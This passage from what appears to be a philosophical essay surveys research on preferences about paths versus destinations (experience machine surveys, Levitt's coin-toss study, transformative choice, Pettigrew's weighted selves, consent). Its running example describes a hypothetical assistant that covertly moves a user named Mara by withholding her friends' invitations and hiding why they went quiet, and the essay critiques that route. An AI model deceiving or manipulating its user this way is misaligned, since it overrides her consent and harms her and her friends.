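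*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports larger surveys of first-year students. Of the 79 students given Nozick's version, 66 (84%) preferred reality. Another version concerned a stranger called Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half outside it, so that neither was his status quo. Boris had enjoyed his time in the machine far more, and about 55% said he should choose the machine for the rest of his life.

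The share choosing the machine therefore rose by about 40 percentage points, but status quo bias may not explain all of that. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) summarizes the rise as 16 points from rewriting the scenario to remove distractions, 12 from choosing for a stranger, and 12 from splitting Boris's past between the two lives. Only the last change directly alters the status quo.

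About a third of the students who rejected Nozick's machine gave reasons that contradicted the terms of his thought experiment, such as a worry that the machine might break down. Nozick's 1974 version let people out every two years, which should have reassured anyone afraid of being stranded, but 9% of those who refused said something to the effect that coming out that often would be depressing. De Brigard has since given more weight to fear of a bad outcome, and in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) he names risk aversion alongside status quo bias as a possible influence on these choices.

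In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) objected that Weijers had made the machine much more enjoyable than reality, so people could value reality and still think the extra pleasure outweighed it. Rowland rewrote the story so that both lives would be equally happy, and 73 of 81 people said that Boris should choose the real one. The encyclopedia calls this study severely flawed because it gave people no way to answer that the two lives were equally good. The criticism of the design is fair, but Rowland asked for explanations, and only one of the 73 indicated that the choice made no difference. Most people seem to care about reality when they lose no pleasure by choosing it.

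The philosopher Basil Smith offered a different explanation of De Brigard's results. He argued that people who leave the machine lose the friends and places they know, and that it is rational to want to keep them. Weijers describes this view in *There's No Place Like Home* (2019) and accepts that it fits his own results as well as De Brigard's. It also fits the arithmetic of the two cities, since someone who would lose a lot by moving has good reason to stay in whichever city they already live in.

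Weijers tested the part of this explanation that concerns relationships. He offered 140 American adults a permanent place in a machine where they would meet enhanced versions of their favourite people but nobody real, and 42% thought they should accept. When he told another 101 that their family and friends had already entered their own machines and could not be contacted, 68% thought they should accept. Accepting would not reunite them with anyone, because each machine held one person, but staying in reality had become the lonelier choice. A good part of the apparent attachment to reality therefore came from wanting to be with the people in it.

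Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven came closer to testing objections to the means when they replaced the machine with a pill, and the share choosing pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. Some people may have objected to the electrodes and the tank, since a pill is a more familiar way to change how one feels. But the pill also leaves people in contact with the real world, as the encyclopedia points out, so it changes the destination as well as the means.

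Taken together, the experiments show that people judge a life differently depending on whether they would be entering it or already living it. This difference could be bias, but it could also reflect what they would have to leave behind, so the experiments don't show that path preferences are mistakes. Weijers's study of relationships is good evidence that what people would leave behind is a real reason.

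### Letting a coin decide

Levitt (2016), in *Heads or Tails*, studied whether people who make a change are glad they did, a question that thought experiments about imaginary machines can't answer. He invited people with a difficult decision to a website where they could toss a simulated coin for advice. Usually heads meant making the change and tails meant staying as they were. The site recorded 22,511 usable tosses in about a year, on questions ranging from whether to quit a job to whether to dye one's hair. Levitt surveyed people after two months and again after six.

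At two months, people whose coin came up heads were about 25 percentage points more likely to have made the change than people who got tails. The effect on important decisions, such as leaving a job or a partner, was about a third of the effect on less important ones, such as going on a diet.

People who make changes differ in many ways from people who don't, so comparing their happiness would prove little. Because the result of the toss is random, Levitt instead compared the heads and tails groups. He divided the difference in their average happiness by the difference in the share of people who had made a change. For example, using invented figures, if the heads group were 0.2 points happier and the share who had changed were 10 percentage points higher, the estimated effect of a change would be 0.2 ÷ 0.1 = 2 points. This estimate is for people whose decision the coin altered, and it assumes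 that the coin affected happiness only through the decision.

Across all decisions, the estimated effect was close to zero at two months and 0.476 points on a ten-point scale at six months. All of the gain came from important decisions, and quitting a job and ending a relationship each had large effects. The published version, Levitt (2021), *Heads or Tails*, reports that people whose coin toss came up for change were also more satisfied with their decisions. If people close to indifference were judging well, they should have been about equally happy either way. Levitt suggests that people may be too cautious about life-changing choices.

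The delay is consistent with people experiencing the downsides of a change early and the benefits later, but it doesn't establish that they do. The study also provides no evidence about moves like Mara's or Daniel's, because the coin toss had no effect on whether people moved house.

Self-selection is a serious problem. Most participants came through media connected with *Freakonomics*, a popular economics brand that Levitt co-founded. They tended to be young, male and highly educated, and all of them were willing to let a coin advise them. Levitt considers whether such people are unusually bad at deciding and had put off changes they obviously needed to make. He doubts it, because he would then expect the changes to make them happier within two months. But if a change is hard at first, even a long overdue one might take more than two months to make someone happier.

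Not everyone answered the surveys either. Participants completed 13,935 surveys at two months and only 8,159 at six. Some had named a friend or relative who could also report what they did, which let Levitt compare people who responded with people who didn't. When the friend or relative reported that a participant had followed the coin toss, about 86% of participants had answered the two-month survey themselves, compared with about 80% when the participant hadn't followed it. People who followed the coin toss and regretted it may have been especially likely not to respond. Levitt thinks the study probably overstates the coin's influence on decisions, but he sees less reason to expect a strong bias in the happiness estimates.

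Even taken at face value, the results are about whether to make a change, not how. Someone who is happier after leaving a job might still have been furious if a colleague had tricked her into resigning. The study gives some evidence that certain people either overestimate the costs or risks of change or favour the status quo, but it doesn't show which, and it gives no evidence that preferences between paths are mistaken. People also reported their happiness six months later, when their values may have shifted.

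### Cold water and remembered pain

Daniel Kahneman and three colleagues compared two paths to the same destination in an experiment published in 1993. Each of 32 volunteers held one hand in painfully cold 14°C water for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant but less so. When the experimenters let them choose which trial to repeat, 22 chose the longer one.

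The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one plus more. Suppose the discomfort was 8 per second at 14°C and, for simplicity, 6 per second during the extra half-minute. The short trial then totals 60 × 8 = 480 and the long one 480 + 30 × 6 = 660, so the short trial is better when judged by return. Kahneman's explanation was that people remember an episode mainly by its worst moment and its end. If their memory averages those two, the short trial scores 8 and the long one 7, so the long one seems better.

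Donald Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Kahneman later found a similar effect in a randomised trial with colonoscopy patients. For some of them, the doctor briefly left the tip of the instrument in place at the end, which prolonged the procedure but made its last minutes less painful. Those patients remembered the whole procedure as slightly less unpleasant.

This is the clearest evidence here that a path preference can be a mistake. Anyone who wanted to suffer as little as possible was wrong to repeat the longer trial, and people might have chosen differently if they had seen the two totals written out. But it isn't a mistake to care about how things end or what one will remember. A doctor could reasonably prolong an examination by a few mildly uncomfortable minutes if that made patients more willing to come back for the next one.

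The result also applies only to hardships along the way. It suggests that Daniel's memory of his last house move may be a poor guide to how bad the next one would be, especially if the last one ended badly. Nobody in the experiment was deceived or lost the option of turning back, so the result gives no reason to discount Mara's objection to what her assistant did.

### Leaving alone and leaving together

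Sometimes people reject a path because they would have to take it alone. To study this, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 American college students what they would accept or pay for a four-week break from TikTok or Instagram. The questions involved real money. For instance, the researchers later drew a random offer to deactivate an account, and students received it only if their earlier answers implied that they would accept. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, report these averages for users of each platform.

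| Who deactivates for four weeks | Value to a TikTok user | Value to an Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user | −$55 | −$47 |
| The user, while the researchers ask other participants on campus to do the same | −$39 | −$37 |
| The user and all other participants on campus | +$24 | +$6 |

On average, students who used TikTok would want $55 to quit by themselves but would pay $24 for everyone to quit together. Someone who saw only that they kept using the app, or that they wanted money to stop, would conclude that they were glad it existed.

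Leaving alone and leaving together end in different places, because a student who leaves alone still has everyone else on the app. But a campus could also reach the point where nobody uses the app if students left one at a time. On these averages, the first to leave would start with a loss of $55 and no assurance that others would follow. Students could therefore want the destination and accept a path on which everyone left at once, but refuse one on which they left in turn. The study didn't offer them the choice of leaving in turn, so this is an inference from the amounts they named.

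Users can refuse to quit first without being biased. Among those who wished that everyone could stop but carried on themselves, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason. They really would have missed something, since their friends were still on the platform. Maps, which the researchers included as an app without a social side, did not show this pattern, and only 5% of respondents wanted a world without it.

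The results are less consistent when the two platforms are considered separately. In the questions about money, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the app's presence on campus. When the researchers asked directly, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said they would prefer a world without the app. Four weeks without an app on one campus is a much smaller change than a world without it, which may explain part of the difference. Some students may also have been willing to pay because they thought the apps were bad for other people.

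Bursztyn and colleagues caution that college students don't represent all users, and they expect the amounts to differ in other groups. Still, this study gives the most direct evidence that the five reasons can operate without the person making a mistake. A student who would quit with others but not alone is consistent. An assistant that recorded only her refusal to quit alone would help keep her on an app she would pay to get rid of.

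## Choices that change the chooser

A transformative choice is one whose outcome changes what the chooser values, in ways she can't fully grasp beforehand. Having a child, emigrating or converting to a religion may be transformative, while a four-week break from TikTok probably leaves a student's values much as they were. Someone who endorses the destination of a transformative choice is endorsing a life she doesn't yet fully understand, and her opinion of it may change once she is living it.

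The philosopher L. A. Paul made such choices a topic of their own. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the first chapter of her book *Transformative Experience* (2014), she imagines a reader with a single chance to become a vampire. All the reader's friends have done it. They love it and would never go back, but they say no human can understand what it is like. Their advice is also hard to use because they now have the preferences of vampires.

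The friends change in two ways, and either change can happen without the other. An epistemic transformation teaches someone what an experience is like, which she could only learn by having it. Paul's everyday example is durian, a Southeast Asian fruit that some people adore and others compare to a dead rat. When you first try durian, you learn what it tastes like, but the rest of your life stays the same. A personal transformation changes what someone cares about most. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Blandine, who wanted for years to play in a band, then lost all interest in music and set her heart on particle physics, without any new experience causing the change. Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, counts an experience as transformative in the strict sense only if it is both epistemically and personally transformative.

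### The argument from parenthood

In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015), Paul applies the idea to the decision to have a first child. Her argument is roughly as follows.

1. To choose rationally in the ordinary way, a person estimates how likely each outcome is and how much she would value it, then takes the option with the highest expected value.
2. Someone deciding whether to have a child usually cares a great deal about what being a parent would be like for her.
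3. She can't know what it would be like until she has a child.
4. Without that knowledge, she has no rational basis for giving parenthood even an approximate value.
5. So she can't rationally decide in this way, whether she decides to have a child or not to.

The expected value of an option is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of probability times value. People are usually uncertain about the probabilities, and decision theorists have rules for choosing without them, such as picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant can follow this rule by ordering steak instead of a risky fish dish, because she knows roughly what good and bad meals taste like. Paul argues that these rules still require values for the outcomes, which a prospective parent lacks.

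Paul denies only that people can rationally choose whether to have children by imagining what parenthood would be like for them. She accepts that they can choose rationally on other grounds, such as needing an heir, and she does not think either choice is wrong.

Choices that may change the chooser's preferences raise a separate problem. *Transformative Experience*, a review of Paul's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, calls the argument above "the argument from radical ignorance" and notes that Paul thinks this possible change makes the difficulty doubly serious. Even a person who knew exactly how much she would enjoy being a vampire would have to decide whether a vampire's enjoyment should count. Paul gives the example of a vegetarian neighbour who was bitten against her will and now loves being a vampire. On Mara's covert route, her assistant would likewise change her life without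 asking, and she would later rate the result 9.

### Rating a life one has not lived

Suppose Mara answers the questionnaire item "Would you like to be in that state?" by rating life in the new city a 10. If the move would be transformative, she can't know beforehand what that life is like, so she must base her rating on something else. She might use facts she can check, such as rents and commute times, reports from people who live there, or the city's resemblance to places she has lived before. She might also simply want to find out what living there is like. All of these are reasonable grounds, but new information affects them differently. New reports should change a rating based on reports, but they matter much less if she mainly wants an adventure.

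Her comparison of the two routes is more reliable. If the new life has an unknown value x, the open route is worth x − 3 and the covert route x − 8, so the open route is 5 points better whatever x is. Her decision to move does depend on x, because the open route is better than staying only if x is above 9. Mara also already knows what it is like to lose a friend or discover a deception, so she has a better basis for rejecting the covert route than for rating the city. A person's uncertainty about a destination is therefore a poor reason to disregard their preferences about how to get there.

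A change in her values does not cancel out this way. After moving, Mara would subtract 3 points for the open route and only 1 for the covert one, so the covert route would score 2 points higher, again whatever x is.

### Asking people who have made the change

The most direct reply to Paul is that people can learn how good an experience is without learning what it is like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, imagine a free funfair attraction called the Mystery Closet. Thousands of customers have gone in, and all of them had an experience that was new to them and that they valued greatly. A newcomer has no idea what happens inside, but she has excellent reason to go in. Likewise, nobody needs to undergo torture to know that a few dollars would not make up for it.

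People can also judge what an unfamiliar experience is like from the behaviour of those having it, or from its resemblance to experiences they have had themselves. Anyone can see that a dog racing along a beach is having a good time without knowing what it is like to be a dog. A childless kindergarten teacher who loves looking after children has some grounds for expecting to enjoy parenthood. These replies count against the fourth step of Paul's argument, which requires the chooser to have no rational basis at all for assigning a value to the experience.

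Paul answers that reports about parenthood are much less uniform. Many of the studies she cites found lower average life satisfaction among parents with children at home, though other results were mixed. She also finds it bizarre to let such figures decide. Her example is Sally, who has always expected a child to make her happy but decides against having one because of what she knows about the odds. Dougherty and colleagues see nothing bizarre in this, since Sally has learned something about how likely her own preferences are to be satisfied. They also reject the worry that relying on evidence from others is inauthentic. They argue that authenticity may require her to aim at satisfying her own preferences, but it doesn't restrict where she gets her evidence.

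A harder question is whether the figures apply to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes Sarah Moss's argument, which uses childbirth as an example. Suppose half of all mothers call the experience miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who isn't sure whether she will have an epidural doesn't know that her own chance is 50%. Prospective parents may differ from the average in many such ways without realising it.

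Even so, this is a familiar kind of uncertainty, and rough estimates are better than none. Testimony seems to be a reasonably good answer to the argument from ignorance, except perhaps in extreme cases such as gaining a new sense, where people disagree about how much anyone can learn from a description.

It does not deal with the change in values, as Dougherty and colleagues concede. The vampires are unanimous, but they would be whether becoming a vampire were wonderful or the bite simply made its victims approve of whatever followed. Similarly, a hundred people whom assistants had moved covertly might all give a score of 9 when interviewed. Their scores would be good evidence of how Mara would feel afterwards, but would not settle how much those feelings should count now.

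### Discovery, small steps and aspiration

Paul herself proposes that a woman considering parenthood ask whether she wants to discover what it is like and who she would become, rather than whether she would enjoy it. She already has an opinion about whether she wants to make that discovery, so she can act on it rationally.

The desire for discovery is a thin basis for some decisions. It leaves out the interests of the child, although Paul could say the same of any purely self-interested choice. It also does little to help someone choose between two transformations, such as becoming a monk and becoming a father, because both would be discoveries. And it requires the person to make the choice. Mara might well move to find out who she would become, but she can't do that on the covert route because she doesn't know she is on it.

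Edna Ullmann-Margalit had raised many of these problems earlier, in *Big Decisions* (2006). She compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for the very small or the very large. She calls it "opting" when a person knowingly makes a big decision that changes her core beliefs and desires and that she can't take back. Converting involves an especially sharp break between the old outlook and the new. In drifting, a person takes one ordinary step after another and sees only in retrospect that together they amounted to a big decision.

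Ullmann-Margalit doubts that people can opt rationally, in the sense of picking the best option by a fixed set of values, because the decision will change those values. But they can still act reasonably by making the break less abrupt and keeping the option to go back, as when a couple live together before they marry. For Mara, this might mean renting in the new city for three months while keeping her flat. This advice concerns the path rather than the destination, so an assistant can follow it without knowing how much she would like living there. But some decisions, such as having a child, don't allow a trial period.

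In Agnes Callard's account of aspiration (2018), a change in values can be rational partly because it happens gradually. Someone who wants to appreciate wine begins with only a vague idea of what there is to appreciate. She acts on what Callard calls proleptic reasons, provisional reasons directed at a value she doesn't yet fully grasp. As she learns, she better understands why she started. Callard thinks parenthood often works like this too, because people may spend years thinking and learning about it before they decide.

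This account fits many real changes better than the vampire's bite. It also explains a difference between the two versions of Mara who end up content in the new city. One tried out the new life and came to value it partly through her own efforts, while the other lost her reasons for staying without knowing why. But an aspirant can be mistaken about what she is learning to value. People can work their way into a cult just as they can into appreciating wine, so taking part in changing her own values does not guarantee that the change is good.

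### Pettigrew's weighted average

Richard Pettigrew asks how a person should choose, given that values change. One of his characters, Aneri, must decide between becoming a police officer and becoming a conservation officer. Conservation work suits her present values. Police work would frustrate her as she is now, but it would lead her to value conformity more, and she would then be slightly more content than she would have been in conservation.

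His answer is to treat a person as a group whose members disagree. Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a blog post about the book, describes himself as a "corporate entity" made up of selves with different values. For each possible outcome s, the group's utility is a weighted average of the utilities of the past, present and future selves:

U(s) = α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + … + αₙUₙ(s)

Each weight α lies between 0 and 1, and together they add up to 1. The value of an action a is then the expected utility

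V(a) = Σ P(s) × U(s),

where P(s) is the probability of s if she does a, and the sum runs over all the outcomes. The probabilities are those of the present self alone. Pettigrew's reason is that all the selves want accurate beliefs, and the present self can already take into account any evidence about what later selves will believe. But the selves don't share a single goal in what they value, so a later self could complain if the present one counted only her own utilities.

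Mara's case involves two selves and no uncertainty. Her present self has weight w and her later self has weight 1 − w. The open route is worth 7 to both, so it scores 7 at any weight. Staying scores 6w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 2w, and the covert route scores 2w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 7w.

| Weight on present Mara | Open route | Staying | Covert route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| 3/4 | 7 | 5.5 | 3.75 |
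| 1/2 | 7 | 5 | 5.5 |
| 1/4 | 7 | 4.5 | 7.25 |

The open route beats staying at every weight. The covert route beats staying when 9 − 7w > 4 + 2w, or w < 5/9, and also beats the open route when w < 2/7. With equal weights, an assistant would therefore choose the open route if it were available, and would otherwise cut Mara off from her friends.

That calculation includes the preferences of someone who may never exist, because the 4 for staying is the rating Mara would give after moving. Pettigrew's formula counts only the selves who exist in each outcome. If Mara stays and her values don't change, her present and later selves both rate staying 6. The covert route then beats staying only when w is below 3/7, and at equal weights staying scores 6 and the covert route 5.5. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, defends a similar restriction, holding that how you would have felt about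 a life if you had never led it is irrelevant to what you should do.

The scores also have to be on a common scale. If Mara's later self doubled all her scores, she would rank everything as before, with the same relative gaps. But in the first calculation the covert route would beat staying at any weight below 5/7 instead of 5/9. Pettigrew proposes ways to match the scales of different selves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Paul's objections that comparisons between selves may not be meaningful and that the method treats a person's future selves as if they were other people. Pettigrew concedes that his rule can give different answers depending on how finely the outcomes are described, which makes it less attractive for a system that has to choose its own descriptions.

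### Who sets the weights

The choice of weights can settle the decision. In a University of Bristol summary of the project, Pettigrew says that most of the work of the book is deciding how to assign them. Some rules that sound fair have startling results. If this year and each of the 30 years Mara had left counted equally, her present self would have a weight of 1/31 and the covert route would score about 8.8. An assistant that set the weights itself could justify almost any change to Mara that she would end up liking.

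The opposite rule gives all the weight to the present. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates and means to give the land to the peasants. He fears he will lose his socialist ideals with age, so he signs a document that only his wife can revoke and makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

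Many people would think that the nobleman's wife should keep her promise, and that his later wish to keep the land does not cancel it. But by then he might have learned something about farming or revolutions that he didn't know when he was younger, and he has to live with the result. The nobleman chose to bind himself, whereas an assistant that held Mara to her present values on its own initiative would be making that choice for her.

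Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, cite Paul and Pettigrew to argue against AI systems that freeze their users' values. They warn that anchoring people to their current values could prevent the experiences through which values often change. They also note that an agent may have a hidden incentive to make its user's preferences more predictable. So an assistant can do harm either by resisting every change in a person or by producing changes that suit it.

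Parfit's case of an offered addiction shows the danger of giving later desires too much weight. Someone offers to inject you with a drug that will make you wake every morning with an overwhelming desire for another dose. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful, though leaving the desire unsatisfied for long would hurt. You will always have plenty of the drug, so you will satisfy the desire every day for the rest of your life. Most people would see no benefit in this, but a theory that measures how well a life goes by adding up satisfied desires implies that they should accept.

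Parfit responds by considering people's preferences about their lives as a whole instead of adding up their separate desires. An addict who gets every dose on time may still wish she had never started. This deals with the addiction but not the covert route, because Mara's later score of 9 is already a judgement about the whole move.

The same problem affects a popular test for public policy. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defended "nudges", which steer people's choices without forbidding any option, on the condition that they leave people better off "as judged by themselves". In a paper that first circulated in 2019, Paul and Sunstein questioned whether this test works for transformative choices. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, explains that people may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values. In the published version of their paper, *As Judged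 by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude that the test has no unique answer in such cases, because people might be happy whichever way they chose. Mara would be content with the result whether she stayed or her assistant covertly moved her. Paul and Sunstein leave open whether another measure of welfare could decide between the two lives, but acknowledge that they may be hard to compare.

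Pettigrew's formula allows one more response, since the weights can differ between outcomes. Someone could give Mara's later self her usual weight after the open route and no weight after the covert one, because in that case the assistant produced her new values by deceiving her. The covert route would then score 2, as it does today. But setting the weights this way requires first deciding which ways of changing a person are legitimate, and the formula does not supply that judgement.

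## Consent before, during and after a change

Consent is the obvious test of whether a way of changing someone is legitimate. An assistant could appeal to what Mara would have agreed to, what she agreed to beforehand, her willingness to continue during the change, or her approval afterwards, but only some of these give it permission to act.

### Preferring and permitting

A preference ranks one thing above another, whereas consent is an act by which one person permits another to do something. Dougherty's *Consent* (2021) describes permissive consent as releasing people from duties. For example, a dentist normally has a duty to keep her hands out of your mouth, and your agreement releases her from that duty. Philosophers disagree about whether a private attitude is enough for consent. In medicine, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, patients seem to need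 to show agreement somehow, though not protesting when a nurse approaches with a syringe can be enough.

People often consent to things they would rather avoid, such as a relative's week-long visit, and they can prefer something without having consented to it. Mara ranks the open route above staying, 7 to 6, but if her assistant gave notice on her flat overnight, she could fairly object that it hadn't asked. People also consent to an act under a particular description, so a patient who agrees to a knee examination has not agreed to knee surgery. When Mara says "I would love to live in that city", she describes a destination but nothing anyone would do to get her there, so she has not consented to any path.

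Consent is valid only if the person is capable of deciding, understands what she is agreeing to and agrees voluntarily. Simmons (1998), in *Consent*, adds that what she agrees to must be acceptable, since most legal systems will not enforce an agreement to become a slave.

A refusal often counts even when it doesn't meet the requirements for valid consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a patient who turns down a safe and urgent operation because he has misunderstood a simple medical fact. His decision is uninformed, but doctors still may not operate on him by force. *The Role of Autonomy in Medical Consent* reports that ordinary people regard consent as valid if the person has the capacity to decide, even if she doesn't use it rationally that time.

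The encyclopedia also considers patients who refuse a treatment that a highly reliable algorithm or language model predicts they will later be glad they received. If consent existed only to protect people's welfare, it would be hard to explain why doctors should respect that refusal. One alternative is non-domination, the idea that nobody should be under another's arbitrary control. On that view, a system that overrode refusals whenever it predicted that people would later be glad would wrong them even if its predictions were excellent.

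On the covert route, Mara wants to leave once her friendships have lapsed, and if the assistant then offers to look for flats, she will accept. She is capable of deciding and nobody is forcing her, but her agreement is not informed, because the assistant knows why her friends went quiet and she doesn't. Her agreement also comes too late to cover the invitations the assistant has already held back. She could never have consented on behalf of her friends, whose messages went unanswered.

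### What someone would have agreed to

Hypothetical consent is the consent a person would have given if someone had asked her, or if she had been conscious, rational or better informed. John Rawls used this idea to defend two principles of justice, arguing that people who knew nothing of their own talents and tastes would agree to them. Ronald Dworkin replied in *The Original Position* (1973) that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all".

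One of his examples is a poker game in which the players discover, in the middle of a hand, that the deck is a card short. The player with the winning hand refuses to throw it in. The others can tell him that he would have agreed to if they had raised the possibility before the game, but this only shows that their solution is fair, which they could have argued directly. In another example, the owner of a painting would have sold it for $100 on Monday, but learns on Tuesday that it is valuable and refuses to sell on Wednesday. Nobody may hold him to a bargain he would have made on Monday.

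Dworkin accepts that hypothetical consent matters when a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding. If the man would have agreed to a transfusion, that helps justify giving him one, because it shows what he wanted at the time.

Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, uses cases like this to partly defend hypothetical consent. He starts from two objections. The first, from Dworkin, is that permission has to be given and not merely imagined, just as water that might have been there doesn't help a thirsty person. The second is that hypothetical consent adds no justification of its own. If the patient would have agreed because she wants to live, her wish to live seems to justify the transfusion by itself.

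To answer the second objection, Enoch compares two unconscious patients who would benefit equally from a transfusion. One would have agreed to it, while the other is a Christian Scientist who would have refused on religious grounds. The two cases clearly differ morally, even if the difference isn't always enough to make treating the second patient wrong. Since the benefit is the same, the difference seems to lie in what each patient would have said. The doctor also doesn't need to know whether the first patient would have agreed because she feared death, felt a duty to her family or wanted to finish a philosophy paper, since any of these reasons would be enough.

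His answer to the first objection is only partial, because he thinks autonomy involves two separate concerns. Nonalienation means living in keeping with one's deep commitments, and hypothetical consent can serve it. Sovereignty means having the last word. When Enoch asks for the salt and his daughter withholds it for the sake of his health, she doesn't threaten any deep commitment of his, but the decision about salting his dinner is still his. What he would have decided in other circumstances doesn't matter. He adds that when someone refuses sex, it is impermissible even if she would have agreed under other conditions.

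Mara's covert route lacks even hypothetical consent. She scores it 2 and staying 6, so she would have refused if the assistant had asked. The open route is a better test of the distinction. If the assistant began it without asking, it would be acting in line with her commitments but ignoring her sovereignty. Enoch mentions Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your taking it without asking. Hypothetical consent is most persuasive when the person can't be asked, but an assistant that talks to Mara every day can ask her.

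### Deciding for a later self

Prior consent is real consent that someone gives before the situation it covers. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore his pleas to be let go. In psychiatry, a Ulysses contract is a similar instruction. A woman with recurring mania might write, while well, that doctors should treat her in the next episode even if she refuses. Such contracts appeal partly because the episode ends, and she can then say whether she would sign again.

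Someone who signs an advance directive and later develops dementia may never be able to judge the result. Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease, painted the same picture every day and read her mystery novel in seemingly random order. Bae (2018) recounts in *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients* that Andrew Firlik, a medical student who met her, described her as one of the happiest people he had known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin asked readers to imagine that she had earlier signed a directive refusing everything but palliative care if she developed dementia. Suppose she now catches pneumonia that antibiotics would cure.

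Dworkin thought Margo's doctors should follow the directive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains his reasoning through two sorts of interest. Experiential interests are interests in how life feels, such as enjoying a painting session, and serving them is pointless once the person can no longer have the experience. Critical interests are interests in having the things a person values actually come about. For example, it makes sense to preserve a sailor's beloved wooden boat for his sake even after he dies. Margo's wish to avoid what she saw as the indignity of dementia was a critical interest, so Dworkin held that it was still hers after she forgot it. He also thought only the earlier Margo was capable of autonomy, and that this gave her authority over what happened later.

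The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagreed in a 1986 article, arguing that whoever decides for a patient must do the best for the patient in front of them, since nothing they do now can improve the past. She also suggested that such a drastic psychological change might leave a different individual, whom the earlier one has no right to bind. In her presentation *Advance Care Planning*, she lists other reasons to limit dementia directives. The people who sign them face barriers to an informed choice and are poor at predicting what life with dementia would be like, and the directives may harm the people who later live with the disease.

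Dresser's doubts about information and prediction seem stronger than her argument about identity, because they apply even if Margo remains the same person. Margo signed away a life she had never lived, which is the same problem Paul raises.

Other philosophers have looked for a position in between. Agnieszka Jaworska points out that people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's may still value their families or helping others even when they are too confused to act on those values. She thinks doctors and relatives should follow the values the patient still has and help her act on them. Jaworska also argues that dementia at the end of a successful life does only limited damage to the story of that life, whereas the patient's survival is at stake now.

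Dworkin's argument gets most of its force from a loss of capacity, but Mara will be as capable of deciding after the move as before. Neither her present self nor her later self therefore has authority over the other on grounds of capacity. If she wrote today, "Never let me be talked into leaving," and wanted to leave in five years' time, she could cancel the instruction. She has also not consented in advance to the covert route. Even if she told the assistant to arrange a move and spare her the details, it could hardly treat cutting off her friends as one of them.

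### The right to stop midway

With continuing consent, the person can withdraw at any point. Participants in medical research have this right, and a patient who has agreed to a treatment several times can still change her mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that non-domination may explain researchers' duty to let participants leave, since participants who couldn't leave would be under someone else's control even if they had joined freely.

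The right to turn back is especially useful when someone can't know beforehand what a change will be like, because it lets her act on what she finds out. But the right is worth less when turning back is harder. Suppose Mara takes the open route and has already been through the upheaval, losing 3 points, when she learns that the new life will be worth only 4 to her instead of 10. If she carries on, her total is 4 − 3 = 1. If she turns back, it is 6 − 3 = 3, minus whatever she loses by returning.

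| Cost of turning back | Total if she turns back | Total if she carries on | Gain from being free to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If going back would lose Mara 3 points, she continues to a life she rates 2 points below the one she left. Nobody has forced her, and she formally still has the right to stop. An assistant that took her decision as approval of the new life would be mistaken, because the decision shows only that going back would be worse. To interpret it correctly, the assistant needs to know how much she would have lost by going back at the time.

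An assistant can also keep it easy for her to turn back, as Ullmann-Margalit advises. Where it can't, it can tell her before she starts when turning back will become hard. Some changes, like surgery, can't be stopped safely halfway through, and then her consent has to depend almost entirely on her decision to begin.

Even when stopping is easy, the right to stop has limits. A person's values may change early on, so that by the time she has seen enough to judge, she no longer wants to stop. And Mara can't use the right on the covert route, because she doesn't know she is on it.

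### "I'll be glad I did it"

Endorsing an act afterwards comes too late to permit it, but people often treat the expectation that they will endorse it as a reason to act. *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman, 2009) examines when this is a mistake. One evening Harman had to choose between working on a paper and going to a film. She realised that she would be glad the next day if she had worked, and concluded that she should work, which seems sensible. But a fourteen-year-old might reason that if she conceives a child now, she will love him and be glad she did, and conclude that she should conceive now. This argument seems bad, although it has the same form.

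1. I will be glad that I made this choice, and my preference for having made it will be reasonable and not based on misleading evidence.
2. If I can expect to have a reasonable preference later, when I will be no worse placed to judge, I should have that preference now.
3. So I should now prefer to make this choice.
4. So I should make it.

Harman argues that the young mother can reasonably prefer that the child she has should exist, even though she may see that her life would have gone better if she had waited and that she would have loved a later child just as much. Harman therefore disagrees with rejecting the first premise in the girl's case on the grounds that love will cloud her judgement.

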